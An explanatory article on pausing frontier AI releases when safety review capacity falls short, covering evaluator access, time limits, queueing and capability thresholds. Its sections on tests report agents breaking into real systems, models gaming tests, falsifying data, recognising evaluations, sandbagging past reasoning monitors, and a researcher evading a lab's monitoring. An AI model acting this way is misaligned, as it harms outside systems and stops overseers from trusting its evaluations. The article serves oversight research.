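# When to pause a frontier AI release because safety review capacity is lacking

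## How frontier models are reviewed before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, a company tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and usually lets some outsiders test it too. These tests, along with any checks of the company's own practices, make up the safety review that informs the release decision. No single authority runs this review, and in the United States most outside testing depends on voluntary agreements.

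Review takes qualified people, time, access to the model, computing power and valid tests. Together these make up review capacity, and any of them can run short while the launch date stays fixed. The developer can then release a model that nobody has properly examined, or it can pause, which means stopping a named activity temporarily, with a stated condition for resuming.

### From training to general release

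A developer trains a model over weeks or months and saves copies along the way, called checkpoints, which can be tested before training ends. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes developers running their own tests throughout development so that they can change the safety measures before anyone uses the model. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, and according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, Goodfire, will also analyse models during training.

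The next step is internal deployment, when the company's staff start using the model for their own work, such as writing code. The model is not yet on sale, but it may already be acting on working computer systems. Outside review does not always come before this step. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, reported in 2025 that xAI had finished its outside tests before broad internal deployment, whereas the outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 finished afterwards. The GPT-5 tests could still inform the decision to sell the model, but they came too late to inform the decision to use it in-house.

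A developer may then give selected customers access before the public. Anthropic described its Claude Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as reported in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), known as Executive Order 14409, developers can voluntarily give federal agencies access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. General release may come much later. The order does not cap the number of partners, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that there are no public criteria for choosing them. Selected-customer access could therefore, in principle, grow into something close to general release.

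Before general release, when a model becomes available to the public or to any paying customer, developers repeatedly test and fix it, as an evaluation specialist explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The Future of Life Institute listed nine outside testers for GPT-5. The longest unbroken access any of them had before release lasted between two and three weeks. They received early checkpoints as well as the versions OpenAI was about to launch. Testing both matters because each round of fixes changes the model, so a clean result on an early checkpoint may not hold for the released version. Three of the eight developers in the institute's comparison (Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) did not mention outside testing for their leading models.

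At launch, the developer often publishes a "system card", a report that includes test results but often little about how the testers reached them. Some testing continues after release.

### What reviewers examine

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as hacking or making a chemical weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one such test, DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67%. These scores are only indirect evidence of what matters for safety, which is "uplift", or how much further a novice gets with the model's help than without it.

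In this kind of test, refusals hide a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, so developers frequently give government testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to a May 2026 announcement by CAISI, as the US centre was then called.

Tests of safeguards and behaviour cover what the model does in practice. In red-teaming, reviewers switch the safeguards on and try to get past them with misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questioning. They also check whether the model lies or takes actions nobody assigned to it, even without a malicious user. According to IT Pro, Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that signed with OpenAI, will examine whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether the existing safeguards would detect it. A single test can produce both sorts of evidence. On DualChem, models often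 recognised that a question had a possible harmful use and answered it anyway, which is a finding about safeguards.

Reviewers should consider the two sets of results together, because a model that cannot help with an attack needs few safeguards against that use, while the safety of a highly capable model may depend entirely on its safeguards. Developers publish safety frameworks that tie levels of capability to safeguards and release decisions.

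Auditors examine the company more than the model. For example, a developer might claim that it logs everything its internal AI agents do and that a person reads the alerts within an hour. Auditors have to inspect the logs and the staffing rota to verify this, because questioning the model can't establish whether it is true.

An independent evaluator tests models and neither answers to the developer nor depends on it for money. An auditor checks whether a developer's claims and practices meet a standard. In everyday use, the terms are often interchangeable. The White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that six technology companies signed in September 2026, commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Some organisations do some of both. Transluce, another of OpenAI's four, will review the company's own behaviour tests to see what they miss. More than 100 signatories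 of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want outsiders to examine AI systems and serious incidents as well as the companies' training, deployment and oversight practices. But an audit needs a written standard, and where none exists the auditor can only check the developer against its own promises.

### Who does the reviewing, and on what legal footing

Developers' own teams do much of the testing. They have the closest access to the model, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk and gives government bodies the means to verify their claims. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

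Private evaluators work by agreement with the developer. METR, a nonprofit, tested GPT-5 for its ability to automate AI research and to sabotage its developer's work. SecureBio tests biological capabilities, and Apollo Research focuses on deception. Until recently, such groups mostly questioned models through a restricted connection. An embedded evaluator is meant to work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the field's first such arrangement in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture, and OpenAI also presented its four agreements as embedded assessments. Researchers quickly disputed the label. One said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment"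 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo may interview.

NPR reported that no law requires developers to bring in outside evaluators. The closest thing to a requirement is in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and must give them adequate access and time. Companies are exempt if the model has already proved comparably safe to another, or if they cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts, so a shortage of evaluators can excuse a company from outside evaluation.

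The US government's testing centre is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the centre still lacked permanent legal standing. Executive Order 14409 sets up a separate track for testing hacking ability and has the head of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that officials completed the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline. The order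 expressly authorises no compulsory licence or clearance, so federal testers who find a danger can warn the developer but cannot use the order to block the launch.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill of 10 November 2026 that would require NSA review before deployment. The bill was still in committee a week later.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also tests models before release by voluntary arrangement. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but its funding has not guaranteed it access to models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until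 US agencies had reviewed them.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Releases sped up, and outside testers often had less than two weeks' notice. The British institute missed at least one model besides Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model to the institute for testing. That summer it also emerged that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had entered real computer systems without permission, some during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Australian officials later revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to files on a government health data portal in June, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British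 testers*. Anthropic also reported break-ins by its own agents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the Hugging Face breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. A review timed only to general release would therefore have come too late to prevent it.

### Failed, inconclusive and missing review

A model that has not clearly passed its review may have failed, had inconclusive results, or never been adequately reviewed. These situations call for different remedies, and much of the confusion about pausing comes from treating them as the same. Three hypothetical models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, illustrate the differences.

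Alder fails its safety review. Its testers have six weeks and everything they asked for, and in the second week they get past its safeguards and obtain working help with a cyberattack. The developer repairs the safeguards, and the testers get past them again. They now have positive evidence of danger. The remedy is to change Alder or restrict who can use it, since hiring more testers would not alter the result.

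Birch's review is inconclusive, although the reviewers have done their job. Two well-staffed teams run the same accepted test of hacking ability, on which the developer's limit is a 50% success rate. One team records 41 successes in 100 attempts and the other records 58, because they gave the model different tools. Neither can show that its set-up is closer to what a real attacker would use. More weeks of the same testing would not help much. Somebody has to devise a better test or make a judgement under uncertainty.

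Cedar's review is incomplete. The developer and a biology evaluator agree on a plan that needs twenty working days, but the evaluator has staff free for only four, so it runs the short question sets and drops the long practical tasks. Every result comes back clean, which makes Cedar look like the safest of the three models. But the dropped tasks were the ones most likely to reveal a problem, so the results would look much the same if Cedar were dangerous. Cedar needs the remaining sixteen days of testing.

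A shortage of review capacity makes a passing result less reliable, but it doesn't invalidate a failing one. If Cedar's evaluator had found a grave danger on its second day, Cedar would have failed, no matter how little of the planned review was complete.

Inconclusive review is harder to distinguish from missing review when the tests themselves are in doubt. Evaluators told NPR they worry about models recognising a test and changing their behaviour to pass. If reviewers learn that this has happened, the test did not measure what they thought it did, and the review of that risk is better counted as missing, even though they did the work and wrote the report.

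The labels also apply to particular risks, not to a model as a whole. SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra's biological capabilities before release, but it cut the scope of its work and got only four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. By that measure, SecureBio's review was inadequate. Astra had other reviewers, including UK AISI, who may have examined its biological risks properly, but a clean result from SecureBio's four days could not have justified the release by itself.

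## How review capacity falls short and how to measure it

Any of the five parts of review capacity (people, time, access, compute and valid tests) can run short, and from the outside one shortage often looks like another. For example, a tester who has three weeks but shares a slow connection with other testers is short of access, and hiring another tester would only add to the load on that connection. Anyone who wants to tie a pause to missing capacity has to know which part is missing, because money fixes some shortages but does little for others.

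### Too few qualified people

Evaluating a frontier model still takes a lot of skilled human work. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff produce each figure. They connect to the new model, choose the software that lets it use tools, and try it on a small practice set. Then they launch six independent runs of every task, about a thousand runs in all. The runs would take a day if nothing went wrong, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff have to restart. Several people then check the runs that look like cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

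METR can't do this for every model. It warns that "limited capacity" may lead it to skip some releases, and in August 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent models it had not measured. An outsider can check the whole field by listing the past year's frontier releases and noting which ones have an independent evaluation for each serious risk, and how long after release it appeared. But METR chooses some models for their relevance to particular risks and others out of curiosity, and it publishes only estimates it is confident in. A missing figure may therefore mean that nobody was free, that nobody thought the model worth measuring, or that the measurement failed. A count of qualified reviewers in each speciality would be better evidence, but only the evaluators can supply it.

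Governments also lack review capacity. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's testing effort in 2023, recalls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) a "small, excellent team" with neither the funding nor the access to work inside the laboratories. The think tank IFP has recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US centre.

External review also requires the developer's own staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that someone at the company has to set up secure access and supervise it, and that the staff who know how may not have time.

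Extra funding adds reviewers, but slowly. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), donations helped it hire researchers from leading PhD programmes between March and June and move some contractors into full-time jobs. Such hiring helps with next year's models but does little for a model due out in three weeks.

### Too little time

In July 2026, testers complained to an Axios reporter that their review periods were shrinking, in some cases from weeks to days. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* doesn't give the testers' names or number, so it is good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

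Some developers' own documents give firmer figures. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo had three days to test the model. Apollo could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days, so it had two days for any test that depended on the reasoning.

With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build special tools for the model or repeat failed runs. This matters most for models with abilities their predecessors lacked. These models most need review, but existing tests are the least likely to detect their new abilities, and a short review consists almost entirely of existing tests.

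Outside testing runs short of time partly because it comes last. Every earlier delay shortens the testing period, since the launch date doesn't move. Taylor compares testing at this stage to checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when the maker can learn that the chip has failed but not which step ruined it.

A shortage of time would be the easiest kind to detect if developers published the dates on which each tester's usable access began and ended. Disclosure is now patchy. The Astra system card lists Apollo's three days, but it gives scores and no duration for the work by SecureBio and by Irregular, a security company. Someone who read only the card would not learn that SecureBio had four days.

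More money for evaluators would help a little, since a larger team can run more tests in parallel. But it can't speed up steps that must happen in order, such as attacking a safeguard again after the developer repairs it. Those steps take time, and only the developer can move the launch date. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that over 20 working days the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators end up having tested something else. This is a real argument against long reviews, but repeating the most important tests on the final version is a better response than giving every evaluator four days.

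### Too little access

Two evaluators can each spend a month on a model and learn very different amounts about it. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels based on what evaluators may do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have.

| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Working days | Where it might be enough |
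|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it and read its answers and reasoning, including versions without safety training | Basic facts about training topics, the deployed system and safeguards | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also settings for its tools and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 | Significant jumps in capability |
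| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | Releases that depend on the result |

A tester who can see the probabilities can estimate how often the model would give a dangerous answer without asking the same question thousands of times. Retraining can reveal an ability that ordinary questions don't. When the paper appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the fullest access, AL3, on a closed model, so the case for it rests on work with openly available models. The paper also bases its levels on public information, and developers may grant more access than they disclose.

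Deeper access can make up for some lost time because it lets testers get reliable results from fewer samples. But it can't fully replace time, since evaluators need longer to use the extra access. For example, SecureBio had versions of Astra with the biological safeguards removed and with OpenAI's safety filters switched off, but only four days to use them.

Testers who have access to a model may still be unable to run enough tests on it. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with other testers, and that they reach the cap on its use before they can run large evaluations. If such a cap allowed METR 50 runs a day, a thousand runs that should take one day would take 20, and a two-week review would end before they were finished.

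Lack of access to a model's reasoning also weakens comparisons with later models. Apollo wanted to know whether Astra recognised tests more often than earlier models. It had never been able to read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

The best evidence that access changes what reviewers find comes from METR's work inside companies. For a risk assessment in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or evaded the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Questioning the model from outside would not have revealed that weakness. METR added that the monitors would have detected the researcher almost immediately if they had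 also covered the researcher's notes and planning, so the same trick would be very hard for current models.

A short access statement for each evaluator would expose most of these problems. It would list which versions the evaluator tested, whether it could read the model's reasoning, what usage caps applied, and what it asked for but did not get. Extra funding for evaluators would do almost nothing to fix these problems, because the developer controls access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers who rely on voluntary access have to stay on good terms with the company.

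### Too little compute or money

Harder tests take more time and computing power. OpenAI tested whether Astra could break into a widely used web browser without human guidance, letting it use up to 64 helper agents. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

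The test material is expensive too. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws, known as zero-days. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy knowledge of these flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. One can cost between $50,000 and $100,000. At those prices, a benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began, and each flaw would lose its value as a test once its details became public. One frontier developer dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That is a bad way to save money after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies during tests.

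If a model's success rate was still rising when the testing budget ran out, the result depended as much on the budget as on the model's ability. Evaluators can report how many attempts the model had at each task, how much computing each attempt could use, and whether the success rate was still rising at the limit. METR checks for this before it publishes a time horizon.

Funding would fix this shortage more directly than it would fix the others. Most of the cost is computing time and staff, and developers and governments could pay for both.

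### Tests that no longer measure the model

A review can have enough of everything else and still fail because its tests no longer work, which can happen when a model becomes too capable for them to measure. METR's task set contains few long tasks, and METR says it can't give reliable time horizons above 16 hours. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). About three months later, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the 16-hour warning. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026), so a model that can do 40-hour tasks might score about the same as one that can do 400-hour tasks.

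Hacking tests have the same problem. OpenAI retired two of them because recent models score too close to the maximum. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in browser software, Astra scored 100% even on its lowest setting. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because some of the flaws had probably appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI then built a version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Irregular's FrontierCyber can still measure improvement, since Astra solved only 86 of its 226 challenges and none of the seven hardest.

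Models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR declined to treat any of the three numbers as a sound measurement.

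METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research work, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. That conclusion may well have been right, but part of the evidence came from the developer, and very little came from METR's own main test. A pause rule that required only a completed METR evaluation would have missed this problem.

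The hardest problem is that models recognise tests. Apollo put Astra in six simulated scenarios designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. In one of them, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo told OpenAI that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Apollo had earlier failed to get meaningful results from Claude Opus 4.6 for much the same reason.

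If a model suspects it is being tested, a failing result can become weaker evidence, as a passing one can. The other shortages do not weaken a failing result. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network and found that it sometimes attacked simulated targets outside the exercise. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered whether the setting was fake and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. UK AISI could not yet tell how much this belief affected Astra's behavior. It also warned that other developers' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

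Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to measure how often it notices. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested much less than GPT-5.5 had. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that it may have noticed less often, or may have noticed and not said so. A low count is therefore not reassuring, though a high one is still a warning.

Testers also cannot assume that they would notice a model deliberately doing badly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, software that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of those failed by GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment shows that OpenAI would probably have missed Astra underperforming unprompted, but not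 that Astra would do so.

Developers can partly fix outgrown tests by paying people to write harder ones, though METR's experience suggests that the new ones may not last long. They can also pay people to read transcripts and catch cheating. Money can't currently fix test awareness, and Chan told Axios that earlier testing, better monitoring and more secure test environments would not solve the underlying problem. Developers still have to decide how to interpret a perfect score. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that the model has it or find better tests.

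### How waiting times grow

If the law required a full review before every frontier release, and there were 30 covered releases a year, three review teams would seem to be enough, with some capacity to spare. At 20 working days per review (the figure the EU's code of practice gives as an example) and 250 working days a year, the work would require 30 × 20 / 250 = 2.4 teams.

They would be enough if a new model arrived every eight days or so and every review took exactly 20. Real releases bunch together and some reviews drag on. A standard model of queues, known as Erlang C, treats arrivals as random and lets review times vary widely around the average (they follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution). The mean wait is then:

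mean wait = chance of having to wait × average review time / (teams − workload)

With three teams, there is a 65% chance that all of them are busy when a new model arrives, and the mean wait is 0.65 × 20 / 0.6, or about 22 working days. The review then takes another 20. With four teams, the chance falls to 29% and the mean wait to about 4 days.

| Releases a year | Teams | Share of team time in use | Mean wait in working days |
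|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 80% | 22 |
| 30 | 4 | 60% | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 48% | 1 |
| 33 | 3 | 88% | 43 |
| 36 | 3 | 96% | 154 |

Waits climb so steeply because a team with nothing to do in March can't use those weeks when four models arrive in June. Only spare capacity can clear the backlog that then builds up. Three teams with 2.4 teams' worth of work have 0.6 of a team to spare. With 36 releases a year, the workload rises to 2.88 teams and the spare capacity falls to 0.12, a fifth of what it was, so a backlog lasts far longer and the next cluster of releases usually arrives before it clears. Reviewers would then be busy 96% of the time, which would look efficient in a budget hearing but would delay each model by more than seven months.

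Several of the assumptions are unrealistic, and some overstate the wait while others understate it. Under the exponential distribution, 22% of reviews finish within five days and 5% last more than 60. Actual reviews would probably vary less, and if every one took exactly 20 days, the wait with three teams would fall by about half. But developers tend to launch in response to each other, which bunches releases more than chance would. Review teams also aren't interchangeable, because a biologist can't take over a hacking evaluation, and a single model may need several specialities at once. Some models will need a second review after repairs. If a quarter of all models did, and each repeat took as long as the first review, there would be exactly enough work to occupy three teams full-time, and their backlog would keep growing.

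The model also assumes that reviewers work through releases one at a time. METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for risks from misaligned AI, and such assessments would spread the work more evenly over the year.

The least realistic assumption is that developers wait. Under voluntary review, a developer whose evaluator is busy can usually launch anyway or accept a shorter test. Cutting every review from 20 days to 10 would reduce the mean wait with three teams from 22 days to less than one, but the shortage would remain because each review would get only half the planned time. Waiting times are therefore a poor measure of the shortage unless someone also records how much of each planned review took place.

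### Signs that a pause rule could use

A rule needs signs that somebody can check before launch, preferably from a short statement by each evaluator and a test plan written before the results came in. Each of the following is a reason to treat the review of the risk concerned as unfinished:

- No qualified independent evaluator examined the risk.
- The evaluator had fewer working days of usable access than its plan required, not counting days lost to outages or usage caps.
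- The evaluator dropped or shortened planned tests, especially long practical ones.
- The developer withheld a model version, the model's reasoning or information that the plan called for, or changed the model substantially after testing.
- The model's success rate was still rising when the testers reached their limit on attempts or computing.
- The score was near the test's maximum or outside the range its makers consider reliable.
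- Reasonable ways of treating suspected cheating put the result on different sides of the developer's limit.
- The model mentioned being tested more often than the plan allowed, or the evaluator stated that its results were not substantial evidence.

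## Capability thresholds and tests that cannot rule them out

An unfinished review delays a release only if a rule requires the delay. The rules in developers' safety frameworks are mostly about capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and list what must be in place once a model reaches one. Whether these rules ever apply when a review is missing depends on what the developer must do when its tests cannot show whether the model has reached a threshold.

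### How a threshold works as a release condition

A capability threshold is based on a threat. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one such threat is a terrorist with basic scientific training who uses a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches the threshold if it gives such a person meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached the threshold, so OpenAI uses substitutes, such as questions about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. It chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached it. If the model gets that score, OpenAI may follow up with slower expert assessments or laboratory studies. Safeguards might include training the model to refuse, monitoring users or limiting who can use it. An internal safety group compares the evidence on the model's abilities with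 the evidence on its safeguards, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection.

Shortages of review capacity cause harm at the testing steps. OpenAI treats even a thorough test's result as a lower bound on the capabilities users may later get from the model.

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, but deciding whether to release it also requires judging how much harm is acceptable. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) discusses "intolerable-risk thresholds", the points at which a severe risk would be unacceptable unless adequately reduced. A highly capable model could stay below such a threshold if its safeguards worked. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit agreed to set these thresholds with outside input. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to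 help set the thresholds, and recommend a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty.

### What the three companies require

OpenAI sets two capability levels in each of three areas. They are meant to identify a risk of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
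| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

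A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security while OpenAI develops it. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to sell it. When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it had not worked out which safeguards would be enough for Critical, so the framework required it to "halt further development" until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted online, objected to this gap and to the lack of a stated level of assurance.

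OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's abilities only when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It attaches a similar condition to outside tests of safeguards. If there are too few evaluators, OpenAI can therefore skip outside review instead of delaying the release.

An older edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in May 2025, came closer to a rule about uncertainty. It allowed a release if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, in place. A model near a threshold would ordinarily need the stronger safeguards, although the policy allowed temporary measures if Anthropic could not introduce them at once.

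According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first edition of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not protect a model in time. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports, and sets out procedures for outside review of the reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's change log does not list a power to hold back a release until the reviewers finish.

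Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an early-warning alert below its "critical capability levels". In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for hacking. Google sped up its work on safeguards and said that a revised model might reach the critical level within months. Version 3 of the framework, from September 2025, calls for a review of the safety case (a structured argument that the risks are manageable) before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level. For levels that concern AI research, it also calls for this review before large-scale internal deployment. Newman and colleagues complained that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

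Promises to stop are common in these documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the developer can protect against it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends being ready to pause for the same reason. But none of the company requirements described above treats a lack of outside review alone as a reason to wait.

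### Acting on proof and acting on doubt

A developer can restrict a model once tests show that it has crossed a capability threshold, or restrict it until tests show that it has not.

Suppose a developer considers a model's hacking ability dangerous if the model succeeds in more than 20% of attempts at a difficult task. If the model fails all *n* attempts, the highest success rate compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The table applies both burdens to four possible reviews.

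| Attempts | Successes | Plausible success rate | If the developer acts on proof | If the developer acts on doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Anything | Release | Wait |
| 10 | 0 | Up to 26% | Release | Wait |
| 60 | 0 | Up to 5% | Release | Release |
| 60 | 30 | At least 39% | Restrict | Restrict |

A developer that pauses only on proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold would release it after no tests, just as it would after 60 clean ones. A shortage of review capacity affects the decision only if the developer pauses whenever tests cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. More testing can then resolve the doubt. In this example, 14 clean attempts would be enough, because they lower the highest plausible rate to 19%.

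The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, that the task represents the real threat and that the model performs as well as it can. Sixty failures by a model that is deliberately underperforming would give the same 5% upper bound. A rule that requires action when tests cannot rule out a capability therefore also has to check for the testing defects described earlier, such as dropped tasks and signs that the model recognised the test.

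OpenAI's framework uses both burdens of proof. If a model scores below the warning levels on automated tests, the safety group may conclude that it lacks High or Critical capability and recommend nothing further. This is close to acting only on proof that the model has the capability. But before the group recommends releasing a model that has crossed a threshold, it must be confident that the safeguards are adequate. Too little capability testing can therefore make a model easier to release, even though too little safeguard testing should delay it.

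If a developer pauses a release only when tests prove that the model has crossed a capability threshold, it can make a pause less likely by giving testers less time. Pausing whenever tests cannot rule out a crossing gives the developer a reason to book evaluators early and give them what they need, because short access may delay the launch. This rule will also delay some harmless models.

### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra

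Anthropic had acted on doubt before the Astra case. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, as it had been able to do for every previous model. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included protection against theft of the model and against "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could apply them instead of pausing the release.

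OpenAI encountered the same kind of doubt at a higher level, and its safeguards were not ready. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. In early August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on Astra and based on those results and expert opinions, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

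OpenAI then paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

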